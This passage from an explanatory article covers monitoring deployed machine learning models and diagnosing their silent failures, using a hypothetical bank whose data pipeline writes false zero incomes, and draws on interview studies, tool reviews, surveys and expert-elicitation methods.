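# Monitoring machine learning models after deployment, and the missing tools for finding out why they misbehave

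## Deployed models, their data pipelines and interpretability problems

A machine learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to past data to make predictions about new cases. Banks use such models to decide on loans, hospitals to identify patients at risk, and online shops to rank products. A model is in production when its outputs affect real users or decisions. From then on, the data it receives, the software around it and the world it describes keep changing, so good results in testing do not guarantee good results a year later. Monitoring means collecting and analysing data from the running system to check that it still behaves as people expect. Existing tools are much less helpful for finding out why a system misbehaves than for noticing that it does. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic papers,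 tool websites and other sources, and found far more on noticing problems than on explaining them.

A hypothetical bank uses a model to score 10,000 loan applications a week from four features (input variables): the applicant's debt, income, employment length and age. The bank approves about 60% of the applications. One week, a job that prepares data for the model starts recording the income of 10% of applicants as zero. No program stops and every applicant still gets a decision, but about 1,000 decisions a week are based on a false income.

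### From source table to outcome

For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. They asked participants to place their own systems and incidents on a common map. The map shows the path of a prediction from source tables through transformations, features, model and decision rule to an action and, later, an outcome.

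At the bank, the source tables hold the raw records. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues, 2026), which uses data from the Danish lender Nykredit, lists what a lender has when someone applies: income statements, tax information, assets and liabilities, a household budget and the purpose of the loan, plus whatever credit registries and credit bureaus can add. Scheduled jobs clean these records, join them and turn them into features. One job might look up a yearly salary and divide it by twelve. Together these jobs form the data pipeline, which delivers one row of numbers per applicant, in this case four. The model turns that row into a score, such as a 7% probability of default.

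A separate rule then converts the score into a decision, such as approving everyone below 10%. People outside the modelling team often write these rules. An engineer at one bank told Leest and colleagues that the bank probably had a hundred times more rules than models. The action is granting or refusing the loan. The outcome is whether the borrower repays or defaults, and it becomes the label, the true answer that the bank can later compare with the prediction.

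The model is usually a small part of the deployed system. Naveed and colleagues point out that much of the operational risk lies in data dependencies, configuration, connecting code and the applications that consume the predictions. An error in the early stages can pass unnoticed into a model that works correctly. In the bank's case, the model receives wrong data and computes what it should for a person with no income.

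### Silent failures

Operators of ordinary software watch response times, availability and error rates, all of which would look normal at the bank during the faulty week. Zero is a legal value for income, since some applicants have none, and the model returns a well-formed score for it. Leest and colleagues write that such systems fail "not with crashes, but through wrong decisions". A participant from a financial technology company described the same kind of failure at a later step, where someone misconfigures a decision rule. The change is technically valid and the system runs normally, but the resulting action is wrong.

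Even the total number of approvals may reveal little about the fault. Suppose the fault affects applicants at random and the bank now refuses everyone with a recorded income of zero. About 600 of the 1,000 affected applicants would otherwise have got a loan, so weekly approvals fall from 6,000 to 5,400, or from 60% to 54% of applicants. Someone who charts approvals might well notice the drop, but weaker applicants that week could also have caused it.

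In 19 of the 36 publicly documented AI incidents in *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), no alert fired (an alert tells staff that a check has failed or a statistic looks unusual), and people discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user complaint. This is only a rough estimate of how often monitoring misses AI failures, because the set is small and excludes incidents that nobody discovered.

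### Labels that come late or never

The obvious safeguard, comparing predictions with labels, is of little use in many systems because the labels come too late. One engineer in the interview study *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) had no idea how well models performed on live data, because feedback always took at least two weeks. In lending, Brunholm and colleagues record whether a borrower defaults within the next 12 months, which they define as having a payment more than 90 days overdue or meeting other grounds such as bankruptcy or a write-off. Under this definition, the invented bank would have to wait a year before it could call a new loan good.

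A lender never gets labels for the applicants it refuses, because it cannot observe whether they would have defaulted. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) analyses the records of a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000 of them. Of those borrowers, 169 defaulted. The accepted applicants are a poor guide to the other 5,780 because the bank refused the people it judged most likely to default. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that a lender that tests its model only on accepted applicants will therefore overestimate how well the model works.

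Acting on a prediction can also make it impossible to check. If a hospital treats a patient early because a model predicted a readmission, it will not find out whether the patient would have come back without the treatment. Some teams avoid this problem by not acting on the model's predictions for a small share of cases. Kozodoi and colleagues had data on loans that a lender had approved at random, and one practitioner told Leest and colleagues about "control traffic", for which the system makes predictions that nobody acts on. Two of the seven focus groups reported that regulation or business risk ruled out this approach.

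The zero-income fault is hard to catch because the 600 people whom the bank wrongly refuses each week never borrow, so they never repay or default. A year later, the default rate among approved borrowers looks no worse than before.

### Kinds of drift

With labels so scarce, teams watch the data for drift, which is a change over time in the distribution of inputs or predictions, or in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Write X for the features and Y for the label. P(X) is then the distribution of the features, and P(Y|X) the probability of each outcome for a person with given features. The usual terms are these:

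- Covariate shift: P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same, as when an advertising campaign brings in younger applicants.
- Concept drift, or concept shift: P(Y|X) changes, as when a recession makes people with the same income and debt default more often.
- Label shift, or prior probability shift: P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same, so that there are more defaulters but they look like the defaulters of earlier years.
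- Prediction drift: the distribution of the model's outputs changes, whatever the cause.

In *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, Shankar and Parameswaran (2021) warn that published definitions of shift often conflict, and they reduce the types to two, concept shift and covariate shift. Their definition of concept shift also includes cases where P(Y) changes but P(X) does not.

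The zero-income fault fits none of these neatly. The applicants are similar to those of the week before, but their recorded incomes have a new distribution, which looks like covariate shift on a chart. The relation between recorded income and repayment has also changed, because a zero used to mean no earnings and now covers many ordinary earners. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an earlier version of the engineer interviews, calls this kind of fault "unnatural data drift". Six of the interviewees had seen missing, incomplete or corrupted data sharply degrade a model.

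The right repair depends on the cause. The bank can retrain its model on newer data if a recession has changed how borrowers behave. But if a data pipeline job is writing false zeros, retraining would only build them into the next model, so someone has to find and fix the job.

### Interpretability problems

An interpretability problem arises when a model behaves differently from how informed people expect and they cannot yet explain why. The idea comes from a common account of interpretability, which *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) summarises as an alignment between a person's mental model of a system and what the system does.

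At the bank, the problem might begin when a credit analyst reviews a refused application that she would have approved, since it lists ten years with one employer and hardly any debt. The model may have learned something odd, someone may have changed the approval cut-off, or the data may be wrong, and at this point nobody can tell her which.

A crash differs from an interpretability problem because the software stops and usually leaves an error message that gives engineers a place to start. A fall in accuracy is also different, because the bank computes it from labels and it may have a ready explanation, such as a recession. An interpretability problem can persist even while accuracy holds steady, since a model can reach correct answers through a meaningless correlation. The model is not always wrong, either. Experts also hold mistaken beliefs about their own field (one practitioner in the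 2020 study called these "superstition"), so a mismatch can end with the analyst changing her mind.

### What practitioners reported in 2020

Hong and colleagues studied how people in companies deal with such mismatches, at a time when most interpretability research looked at one person working with one model. They interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies for about 52 minutes each. Seventeen called themselves data scientists or machine learning engineers, and the others were two software engineers, two product managers and a user-experience researcher. The interviewees worked in fields including banking, health care, transport, manufacturing and social media. The researchers then coded the transcripts in several rounds to find out who does interpretability work, when and why.

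Three roles came out of this. Model builders design and test the model and connect it to the company's data. Model breakers check whether it behaves as it should, often without knowing much about machine learning. They include domain experts (people who know the subject of the model's predictions), product managers and auditors. Model consumers use the predictions in their work. At the invented bank, the data scientists are builders, the credit analysts are breakers and the loan officers are consumers, though one person can hold several roles. This division explains much of the difficulty, because the analyst who notices a strange refusal can't see the data pipeline. The engineer can read every job in the pipeline but has no reason to find the refusal strange.

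Interpretability work started well before deployment. Builders and breakers chose features and went through test cases together, and builders tried methods that explain single predictions but had mixed feelings about how stable the results were. Many participants said, however, that problems arose after the model had gone into production, when they had to understand the behavior of a whole infrastructure and not just the model.

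Before integrating a model into the live system, P4, a lead data scientist at a software company, asked a colleague to look over all the parameters. She told P4 to just use the ones from last time. P4 regarded this as closer to a data engineering bug than to a fault in the model, but could not be sure from the outside which of the two was causing trouble. The "grueling part", P4 said, was figuring out which side had the problem and then getting the right people to fix it. Hong and colleagues do not report what the old parameters did. Inspecting the model's internals would not have been enough to find the cause, because one possible cause was the decision to reuse old parameters, which P4 and the colleague had made in conversation.

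Other participants described similar experiences. P5, a data engineer at a bank, sometimes felt they were "doing some worrying for the data scientist" about changes in the incoming data, and said a rerun over two years of historical data could take several days to show results. Six more participants said such cases could lead them to inspect parts of the system beyond any single model. Questions also came from the consumers' side. P9, who worked in finance, said sales representatives were often more curious than customers about why the bank had denied a loan, so they might be the first to ask in the zero-income week.

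The sharpest complaint about tools came from P16, a physician who worked on hospital models. P16 said that when a model is ready to deploy, the engineers who run the software first ask how to test it, debug it and keep checking that it works, and "that's where your tools really really fall short". In response, Hong and colleagues briefly proposed three kinds of support after deployment. They suggested visualisations for following a live model's behaviour, automatic anomaly detection based on stated critical expectations, for instance ones learned from domain experts, and tools that quickly point users to the change or fault that caused a problem.

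Under the proposal, a credit analyst at the bank might state that hardly any applicant with a current employer has an income of zero. Software would test each week's applications against that expectation and raise an alert when the share of such cases jumps. A chart would show which applicants the jump affects, and a tracing tool would lead an engineer to the pipeline job that changed.

Hong and colleagues did not build or test what they proposed, so their proposal is only a diagnosis. They argued that much of the trouble arises after deployment and outside the model, and they named the tools that were missing in 2020. Later studies of what teams record and later trials of the methods make it possible to check both claims.

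The evidence for this diagnosis has limits. The researchers recruited acquaintances in industry, asked them for further names, and invited people who had met interpretability issues or had to explain models to others. Such a sample can illustrate the problems but can't be used to estimate how common they are. The researchers relied on participants' descriptions of their work and did not observe it. Most participants were data scientists, so the study describes breakers and consumers mostly from the builders' point of view. It also excludes systems that act with little or no human involvement, such as warehouse robots and self-driving cars, where there may be nobody to notice an odd decision.

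## What teams monitor and what their tools leave out

A 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues lists 60 monitoring tools, including 22 open-source packages and 24 commercial online services. Most of the tools record something about a model's inputs and outputs. Whether these records are enough to explain a fault depends on what else could be recorded and who examines them.

### Five layers and their owners

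Naveed and colleagues divide a production system into five layers, only one of which contains the model.

| Layer | What a team can record | At the invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Missing or invalid values, age of the tables, drift in the features | Share of applicants with an income of zero |
| Inference | Inputs the model receives, its predictions, its accuracy where labels exist, results for each slice | Average predicted probability of default |
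| Agents | Steps taken, calls to other software, completion of the task | Nothing, since the model only scores applications |
| Serving infrastructure | Availability, network faults, use of computing power | Load on the scoring server |
| Application and business | Decisions, user behaviour, income and losses, compliance with rules | Share of applications approved |

The agent layer exists only where a language model plans several steps and carries them out with other software.

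Different people are responsible for different layers. In four of Leest and colleagues' seven focus groups, data engineers tracked the quality of the tables, while machine learning engineers usually monitored the features and predictions at scoring time. In three groups, business staff who configure decision rules monitored the resulting actions alongside the machine learning team. Platform engineers managed tools and infrastructure. The study's catalogue contains no signals from agents, so it lists no owner for that layer.

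At the bank, the false zeros would therefore be in the data engineers' tables, while the fall in approvals would appear on a chart that the credit department watches. Neither group would have an obvious reason to look at the other's data.

### What seven focus groups recorded

Leest and colleagues held their seven sessions in six organisations, because two teams came from the same bank. Each session lasted 54 to 82 minutes and had four to nine participants. The researchers asked how an incident had surfaced and how the team had found its cause, rather than asking directly which kinds of information the team used. They then searched the transcripts for every item that a team recorded systematically.

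| Recorded information | Example | Sessions (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | Share of cases the model marks as positive | 6 |
| Features as the model receives them | Share of missing values in each feature | 5 |
| Actions | How often the system intervenes | 4 |
| Outcomes | Share of visitors who buy | 4 |
| Operation of the model | Response time | 3 |
| Feature tables | Consistency of a column | 3 |
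| Source tables | Number of rows | 2 |
| Decision rules | Version of the configuration | 1 |

Teams recorded the most information around the model and the least near the source of the data, even though six of the seven groups named damaged or missing data as a main cause of failure. They used predictions as a general warning sign, since almost any earlier fault can shift them. Sometimes the first sign was even less specific, as at an online retailer where an alert showed that the model was handling far fewer cases than usual. An engineer then found that one feature was arriving empty from an earlier stage.

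A team can track many metrics and still miss the zero-income fault at its source. Six groups counted missing values, but a false zero would not change that count. Three tracked the minimum and maximum of a column, but the minimum income at the bank is zero even in a normal week, so it would stay the same. Comparing this week's whole income distribution with last month's would reveal the change, but only one group mentioned such comparisons among the metrics for its tables. Most of these teams would probably first see the fault as a rise in predicted defaults.

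Teams would then have an alert with no explanation, a problem that four groups described. If the predictions shift and nobody has recorded the state of the data at earlier stages, the team cannot tell a fault from a harmless change in the applicants. Likewise, if a table looks odd but nobody records the later stages, the team cannot tell whether the oddity affects any decision. A participant at a bank wanted data quality tracked "at each interface, before going to the next".

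However, two groups said that broad monitoring gave them many false alarms. One of them reduced these by combining signals, treating a shift as important only if, for example, the share of missing values in a feature and the distribution of predictions changed together.

Outcomes were harder to record than anything inside the system. One team could not link changes in its business figures to a new model, because the effect was small and much else changed at the same time. Another wanted customer feedback but had nowhere in its product to collect it. Teams with less monitoring experience also tended to prioritize building models over running experiments to measure their effect.

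The low count for source tables may understate what some companies record about their source data. The 37 participants included 17 data scientists, 15 machine learning engineers, three platform engineers and two business staff. None described their role as data engineer, although data engineers do most of the work on tables. Any records the sessions missed would not help a machine learning engineer who doesn't know they exist. Leest and colleagues also relied on what participants told them and did not inspect dashboards or alert settings.

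### Tools that each hold part of the picture

Leest and colleagues argue that the main weakness of current tools is fragmentation. Each product holds some of the information that an investigator needs, and nothing connects it with the rest. They group the products as follows:

- Platforms for observing models, such as Arize, Fiddler and WhyLabs, hold statistics on features and predictions and measure performance for separate slices.
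- Platforms for observing data, such as Monte Carlo and Datadog, hold statistics on tables, details of each job's run and automatically drawn graphs of which data depends on which.
- Cloud services such as Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's SageMaker hold measurements of the running model and detect drift in its inputs and predictions.
- Libraries such as Great Expectations and Deequ let a team write checks on its data and run them automatically.

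Suppose the invented bank used a product from each group. The first would show that predicted defaults rose on Monday, and the second might show that a new version of the income job started running on Sunday night. Someone would still have to suspect a connection, find both records and compare the times. A participant from a financial technology company said it tracked every version of its configuration but did not automatically match version changes with sudden changes in the data. Investigators therefore compare error messages from several systems by hand, write to the teams that supply the data, and ask business analysts whether something happened in the outside world.

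Leest and colleagues propose a common graph as the remedy. Each node would represent one part of the system, such as a table, job, model or decision rule, and each record would belong to one node. An engineer could start from the node with the alert and see what had changed in the nodes that feed it. Lineage graphs already do this for part of the data pipeline, but only two of the seven groups had one.

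The argument is plausible, but Leest and colleagues did not test it. They write that fragmentation "likely contributes" to the gaps they found, and they did not compare teams with connected tools to teams with separate ones. Some of the trouble also comes from how companies divide the work. If the bank's data engineers own the income job and the machine learning engineers cannot read its records, buying a single product will not by itself give them access.

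These groups of products also overlap more than they used to. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, Arize covers four layers and the open-source tool Evidently covers three. Those classifications rest largely on the vendors' own descriptions, and a product that collects data from four layers may not connect them.

### What software does and what people still do

The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues covers only monitoring in real production settings. Of its 94 sources, 37 are academic publications and 57 are gray literature, meaning material from outside the usual academic channels. Tool websites make up 39 of the 94. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a 2025 review by the same group (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues), covers a different collection of 136 papers, so its counts are separate from those given here.

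No source in the 2026 review covers all five layers, and only eight cover four. Most cover one or two, usually including inference. A system without agents has only four layers, so a tool for the bank's loan model could be complete without covering a fifth. The lack of sources covering even four is more serious, because it means most approaches miss either the start or the end of a prediction's path. Concept drift is the least monitored property, with two sources, which is unsurprising because detecting it directly requires labels that often come late.

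Naveed and colleagues also divide monitoring into six steps and ask how much of each step runs without human help. Applied to the bank, the steps look like this:

1. Define: someone decides to track the share of applicants with an income of zero, takes last year's 2% as normal and sets an alert at 4%. People mostly choose the metrics by hand, with some software support for setting baselines and thresholds.
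2. Observe: the data pipeline records the share each week. Engineers usually have to add the code for this, after which collection runs by itself.
3. Detect: software compares the new value, about 12%, with the limit of 4%. This step is mostly automatic.
4. Notify: the system sends an alert, which is fully automatic. A dashboard helps only if someone looks at it.
5. Analyse: an engineer reads logs, compares groups of applicants and looks for the cause. This work is largely manual, sometimes with partial help from software.
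6. Respond: the team repairs the fault. The review names only two automated responses, which are blocking unacceptable outputs and retraining the model.

The bank needs someone to repair the income job, so neither response would help. None of the techniques the review lists makes that repair automatically.

The first step also deserves more attention than it gets. Comparing 12% with 4% is easy once somebody thinks to count zeros. A bank with four features could count them for every feature, but a company with thousands of features and several models has to choose which features to check or accept a very large number of alerts.

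Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. Seventy percent had encountered problems in a running system, most often a decline in the model's performance. Respondents found monitoring tools hard to set up, especially when they had to connect a tool to an existing system or choose thresholds for alerts. They also reported extra work, heavy storage use and alert fatigue, where people get so many alerts that they stop paying attention. Many used Prometheus and Grafana, general tools for collecting and charting software measurements. A few preferred to monitor by hand because the automated products were too complicated or did not suit their field.

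Respondents wanted software that would create and install monitors for them, better support for monitoring performance and fairness, and recommendations for resolving problems. The first request concerns the define step and the last concerns the response. Better detection algorithms were not among the main requests, although a good deal of the research is about them.

The survey cannot show how common these difficulties are. The researchers found 63 respondents through social media and direct messages and paid another 28 through Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. About a third lived in Pakistan, and just over half had three years' experience or less with machine learning systems. Hira Naveed led both the survey and the 2026 review, so their agreement is not fully independent.

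Shreya Shankar and colleagues found similar problems when they interviewed 18 machine learning engineers for a study first released in 2022. According to Naveed and colleagues' summary, the engineers described deployment and maintenance as repetitive, manual work that depended on the whole team. They had particular trouble tracking data quality, investigating alerts, navigating complicated pipelines while repairing a live fault, and debugging rare errors. More tools have become available since then, but the 2025 respondents still wanted help after an alert had fired.

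### The 77% figure

Leest and colleagues cite a much-quoted survey finding that 77% of respondents reported having either no monitoring tool or a custom-built one. The figure comes from the Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety's *The State of Production ML in 2024* (2024), which analyses 177 responses. Practitioners submitted them between 14 September 2024 and 15 January 2025, according to the institute's *State of Production ML reports*. Respondents chose to take part, so the results describe them and not the industry as a whole.

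The institute's published results do not include the 77% figure. In-house systems make up 52% of the answers to their question on monitoring tools, and they give no share for teams without a tool. A later newsletter from the Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety gives preliminary figures for 2025. About 40% of organisations had no monitoring, up 10 from the year before, and 20% used custom tools, down 7. If these changes are in percentage points, the 2024 figures would be about 30% and 27%, or 57% together.

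The 77% may come from counting blank answers as "no tool". If 85 people answered the question, 52% of them would be 44 people with in-house systems. Adding the 92 who left it blank gives 136 of 177, or 77%. This is a guess, because the institute does not publish how many people answered that question, only that each question got between 81 and 170 answers. People may skip a question about tools for many reasons, including not knowing the answer.

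Even if the 52% total is correct, it combines teams that have no monitoring with teams that built their own. Teams without monitoring may not notice a fault for months, but an in-house system may suit a team's needs better than any product on sale. Uber's in-house platform Michelangelo, for example, includes monitoring. The 52% is therefore better evidence that packaged tools did not suit many teams than that those teams had no monitoring.

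This appears to be changing. In the institute's next survey, *The State of Production ML in 2025* (2025), which had 135 responses, in-house systems fell to 41% of the answers on monitoring tools and Evidently rose from 19% to 27%. Despite this apparent shift toward packaged tools, monitoring remained the most frequently chosen difficulty, at 42% compared with 45% a year earlier. The two surveys drew different volunteers, so small changes between them mean little.

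### The duty to monitor in European law

In the European Union, some companies will soon have a legal duty to monitor. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to set up and document "post-market monitoring" in proportion to the risks. The provider is roughly the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. It must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, follow a written plan, and use the results to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness generally count as high-risk, so the invented bank would be covered if it built its own model and used it in the EU. Amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that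 month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Article 72 does not prescribe metrics or alert thresholds, so each provider still has to decide what to record.

### The tooling gap and the vendors' claims

A bank looking for monitoring software in 2026 could easily find products that store its features and predictions, compare them with an earlier period, draw charts and send alerts. It would find much less help deciding which expectations to test or connecting an alert to the job that changed. Once it had found the cause, its own engineers would have to fix it. The gap is narrower than the one Hong and colleagues described in 2020, because live charts and automatic alerts are now widely available, but engineers still search for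 the cause mostly by hand.

It is also unclear how well the available products work. Of the 94 sources in the 2026 review, 78 present a tool or a method. Naveed and colleagues found no formal evaluation in 45 of these, and 42 of the 45 are gray literature, mostly tool websites. Another 24 report an offline or controlled test. Most of these tests used stored data, and only two were studies with users. The remaining nine report an evaluation in live production.

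Existing tests mostly measure things like detection accuracy and speed, and rarely measure whether staff find the cause sooner or the business makes fewer bad decisions. A monitor could score well on such a test by raising an alert in the zero-income week, even if the bank's engineers spent the next two weeks looking for the cause in the wrong place.

Vendors often publish figures that don't measure how well their tools find faults. Coralogix claims that more than 4,000 teams use its product, and Superwise says it has monitored over 10 billion predictions. If true, these figures show that the products have customers and can handle a lot of data, but not how many faults they miss or how many false alarms they raise. Sentry's claim that incidents are resolved 20–30% faster is more relevant, but Naveed and colleagues list it among the claims without a formal evaluation. Without a comparison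 group, nobody can tell how much of such an improvement came from the tool.

A vendor's documentation is reasonable evidence of what a product can record, since a customer can check it in an afternoon. Claims that a product improves diagnosis need stronger evidence. Some vendors may have unpublished tests, and the review left out sources whose terms restrict research use or comparison with competitors. A buyer can still run its own test. For example, the bank could replay the week of false zeros through a trial version, without telling its engineers what had gone wrong, and time how long they take to trace the problem to the income job.

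## Asking domain experts what to expect and writing it as checks

The bank can set a sensible limit on the share of zero incomes only if somebody knows what share is normal, and a credit analyst probably does. Leest and colleagues found that teams in five of their seven focus groups relied on such knowledge without writing it down. One participant said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool". Analysts and product teams looked over the outputs informally and complained if something seemed wrong, sometimes with "an angry phone call".

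Only two groups, one at a bank and one at an online retailer, had turned expectations about features or predictions into rules that software could test. One team knew that its model normally marked about 5% of cases as positive, so a jump to 20% would mean something was wrong with either the population or the model.

Relying on phone calls would work badly in the zero-income week. If the bank has 200 loan officers, 600 wrong refusals would average three per officer, and few officers would report three odd cases.

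### Ways to ask

Researchers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out what experts know. Kerrigan, Hullman and Bertini (2021), in *A Survey of Domain Knowledge Elicitation in Applied Machine Learning*, examined 28 papers from 1995 to 2020 in which researchers questioned domain experts. They found 73 combinations of what the researchers asked, how they asked it and what they did with the answer. The researchers used almost all of these to build a model and only six to evaluate one, so the survey is more useful on how to question experts than on monitoring.

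One place to start is the data dictionary, which lists every column and what it means. Before building anything, P9, the data scientist in finance whom Hong and colleagues interviewed, would ask a business colleague to explain in their own words what drove the outcome. The two then went through the dictionary and discussed which variables were relevant. P9 did this to choose features, but the same meeting can produce expectations. For each row, the bank's engineer could ask the analyst what a zero means, whether the value can be blank, what the largest believable value is and which other columns it has to agree with. For income, the analyst might say that about 2% of applicants earn nothing and that almost none of them have an employer.

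Experts can use test cases to record knowledge they find hard to put into a rule. The analyst could pick 30 past applications, write down the decision she would expect for each, and have the bank score them again whenever someone changes the model or the pipeline. P16, the hospital physician, worried most about "catastrophic misclassification", such as failing to treat a critical patient in intensive care, so it makes sense to include cases where a mistake would be catastrophic. The bank should store the cases as raw records, because finished rows of four features would bypass the income job and all 30 cases would pass even in the zero-income week.

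An engineer can also ask about the direction of an effect, for example whether a higher income could ever make someone a worse risk if everything else stayed the same. Researchers seldom ask this. Only one of the 73 combinations in the survey concerned the direction of a feature's effect, and two concerned constraints on the model. Kerrigan and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people find it easier to say whether something has an effect than how strong the effect is. The analyst can therefore probably judge the direction of income's effect better than how many percentage points an extra €500 a month would take off the default risk.

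All of this takes experts' time. Hong and colleagues' participants had trouble arranging meetings, and none mentioned building or buying a tool to collect experts' feedback. *Data Therapist* (2025) describes one possible tool, which uses a language model to generate questions about a dataset. The expert can answer them or attach notes to particular parts of the data. The trial involved four pairs of experts, from accounting, molecular biology, political science and computer security. One member of each pair used the tool for 45 minutes, and the knowledge collected scored well. The tool was meant to help people design charts, so these scores are not evidence that checks based on the same knowledge would catch faults.

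### What a stated range implies

Suppose the analyst expects the bank to approve between 55 and 65% of applications in nine weeks out of ten. A weekly alert on that range will fire about five times a year when nothing is wrong (52 × 0.1 = 5.2). The bank could tolerate that for one check, but with 20 such independent checks it would get about two false alerts a week.

The engineer could instead ask for a range that holds in 99 weeks out of 100. If the weekly rates follow a bell curve around 60%, this range runs from about 52 to 68%, and a false alert comes about once every two years. But this wider range would miss the drop to 54% in the zero-income week, which the narrower range would catch.

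The analyst's range allows for different people applying in different weeks, for instance after a holiday or during an advertising campaign. A range calculated from the number of applications alone would be too narrow. If every applicant had the same 60% chance of approval, the rate for 10,000 applications would fall between 59.2 and 60.8% in nine weeks out of ten, a range about one-sixth as wide as the analyst's.

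Her range may still be too narrow, because experts tend to be overconfident, as the statistician O'Hagan notes in work cited by Kerrigan and colleagues. If the rate stays within her range only seven weeks in ten, rather than the nine she expects, the alert will fire about 16 times a year. O'Hagan also warns of anchoring, where people stay close to the first number they hear, and the availability heuristic, where they judge by the examples that come to mind most easily. The engineer should therefore ask for her range first, then compare it with last year's 52 weekly rates.

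People seem to reason more easily about frequencies than about abstract probabilities, which is why the question above is about weeks out of ten. The analyst can also test her stated median by imagining a prize for correctly guessing whether next week's rate will be above or below it. If she stated 60% but would rather bet on "above", her real median is higher than 60%.

Established protocols exist for questioning several experts when a decision has more at stake. SHELF uses fixed templates to guide and document the session, and has the experts reach a consensus. Cooke's protocol combines their separate answers with a mathematical rule. In Delphi, experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others said. Only one of the 28 papers in the survey named such a protocol, Delphi, which it used to settle disagreements about labels. In 24 of the 73 combinations, the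 papers did not explain how the researchers had obtained the knowledge. The answers were checked in only 18, even counting checks as simple as asking a second expert.

A full protocol would be excessive for setting a limit on how many incomes can be zero. Asking two analysts separately, and having them talk if they disagree, would already be more than most of these papers report. The engineer should also write down who gave the number, when and why, because whoever has to decide what to do when the check fails two years later will need that information.

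### Describing events in advance

A range can show that a number is unusual but not what happened. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) proposed collecting descriptions of whole events so that the engineer on duty could recognise one when it happened. Its example is an online shop whose model predicts which customers will leave. If the shop advertises to young people, its customers get younger but the model remains valid. If a competitor advertises to young people, the shop's young customers start to leave, and the pattern the model learned no longer holds. Software that monitors only the features detects drift in both cases and cannot tell them apart.

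At the bank, the proposed method would work as follows:

1. An engineer asks colleagues in marketing, lending and data engineering which events could change the applications. One answer is an advertising campaign for young people.
2. The analyst estimates the effect and how sure she is. She expects the average age of applicants to fall to 35, give or take 2 years. The engineer stores this as a normal distribution with mean 35 and standard deviation 2, and adds how common the event is, how long it should last and, if known, what to do about it.
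3. When software detects drift, it calculates how well each stored event explains the new data. The formula is P(M | D) ∝ P(M) × P(D | M), where M is the event, D the recent data, P(M) how likely the event was beforehand and P(D | M) how probable such data would be if the event had occurred.
4. The software also compares each event with an ordinary week, as described by the training data. The ratio of the two probabilities of the data is the Bayes factor. The engineer sees these factors beside the names of the events, or the system starts the stored response if the highest factor passes a limit.

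Suppose the average age is normally 41, give or take 1 year, and this week it is 37. Ignoring the small sampling error in an average of 10,000 ages, that average is about 900 times more likely with the campaign than in an ordinary week. If the analyst had instead predicted 35, give or take only half a year, it would be only twice as likely. Her overconfidence would have made the right explanation easy to miss, even though her prediction was no further off.

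Leest and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations for their 2024 proposal, where they accepted an event if its Bayes factor was above 5. Accurate, confident estimates identified events best, but inaccurate ones could still work if the expert had said they were very unsure. The simulations don't show whether people can supply good enough estimates, and the researchers planned to involve real experts and engineers later. The method can also choose only among events that someone has described. If that includes a recession but not a broken income job, the recession may score highest in the zero-income week, since both lower the average income.

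### When the expert and the model disagree

P12, who headed machine learning at an internet company and oversaw more than 50 models, told Hong and colleagues that her team could express many users' expectations as shape constraints, which are rules the builder imposes on the relation between a feature and the model's output. The most common is monotonicity, which allows the output to move in only one direction as the feature increases. In P12's example, a model could never count a higher grade average or law school admission test score against an applicant. She could guarantee this to users, who could understand it without knowing how the model worked.

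For the loan model, the analyst's constraint would be that, of two applicants with the same debt, employment length and age, the one with the higher income never gets the higher predicted probability of default. This could be what P2, who ran a consulting firm, called a "superstition", even though it seems obvious. P2 tried to find out clients' firm beliefs early on and expected most to be true and some to be folk wisdom.

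P12 described a way to test these constraints. The builder trains the model with and without the constraint and compares the accuracy of the two versions on recent loans that neither has seen. If they do equally well, the bank can keep the constraint. If the constrained version is clearly worse, something in the data conflicts with the analyst's expectation, and someone has to find out what. P12 said that good tools for this step were missing.

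Suppose the unconstrained loan model treats applicants with monthly incomes above €20,000 as unusually risky. The analyst pulls 50 of these applications and finds that many list a yearly salary as monthly income, because a data-processing job failed to divide it by twelve. In that case her rule about borrowers is right, the model has correctly learned a pattern in bad data, and an engineer has to fix the job. If the incomes are correct and these applicants did default more often, perhaps because they lived on commissions that stopped coming in, her rule was wrong, at least for that group.

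Comparing default rates can mislead, because a bank knows repayment outcomes only for the people it approved. It lends to someone with a low income only if the rest of the application is strong, so its low-income borrowers may repay better than low-income applicants in general would. Among borrowers, higher income can then seem to have no effect on defaults, or even to raise them, although the analyst is right that it lowers them among applicants. If the bank approved some loans at random, those would give a fairer test.

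Some disagreements are about what counts as correct. In one of Leest and colleagues' focus groups, data scientists considered predictions correct if they matched the rate in the population, such as 10%, while business staff wanted the system to trigger a certain rate of actions. At the bank, the credit department may want 60% approvals even when applicants have become riskier. An experiment can't settle which measure of correctness to use, so the bank should check the approval rate and the average predicted default rate separately and make someone responsible for each.

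### Turning a statement into a check

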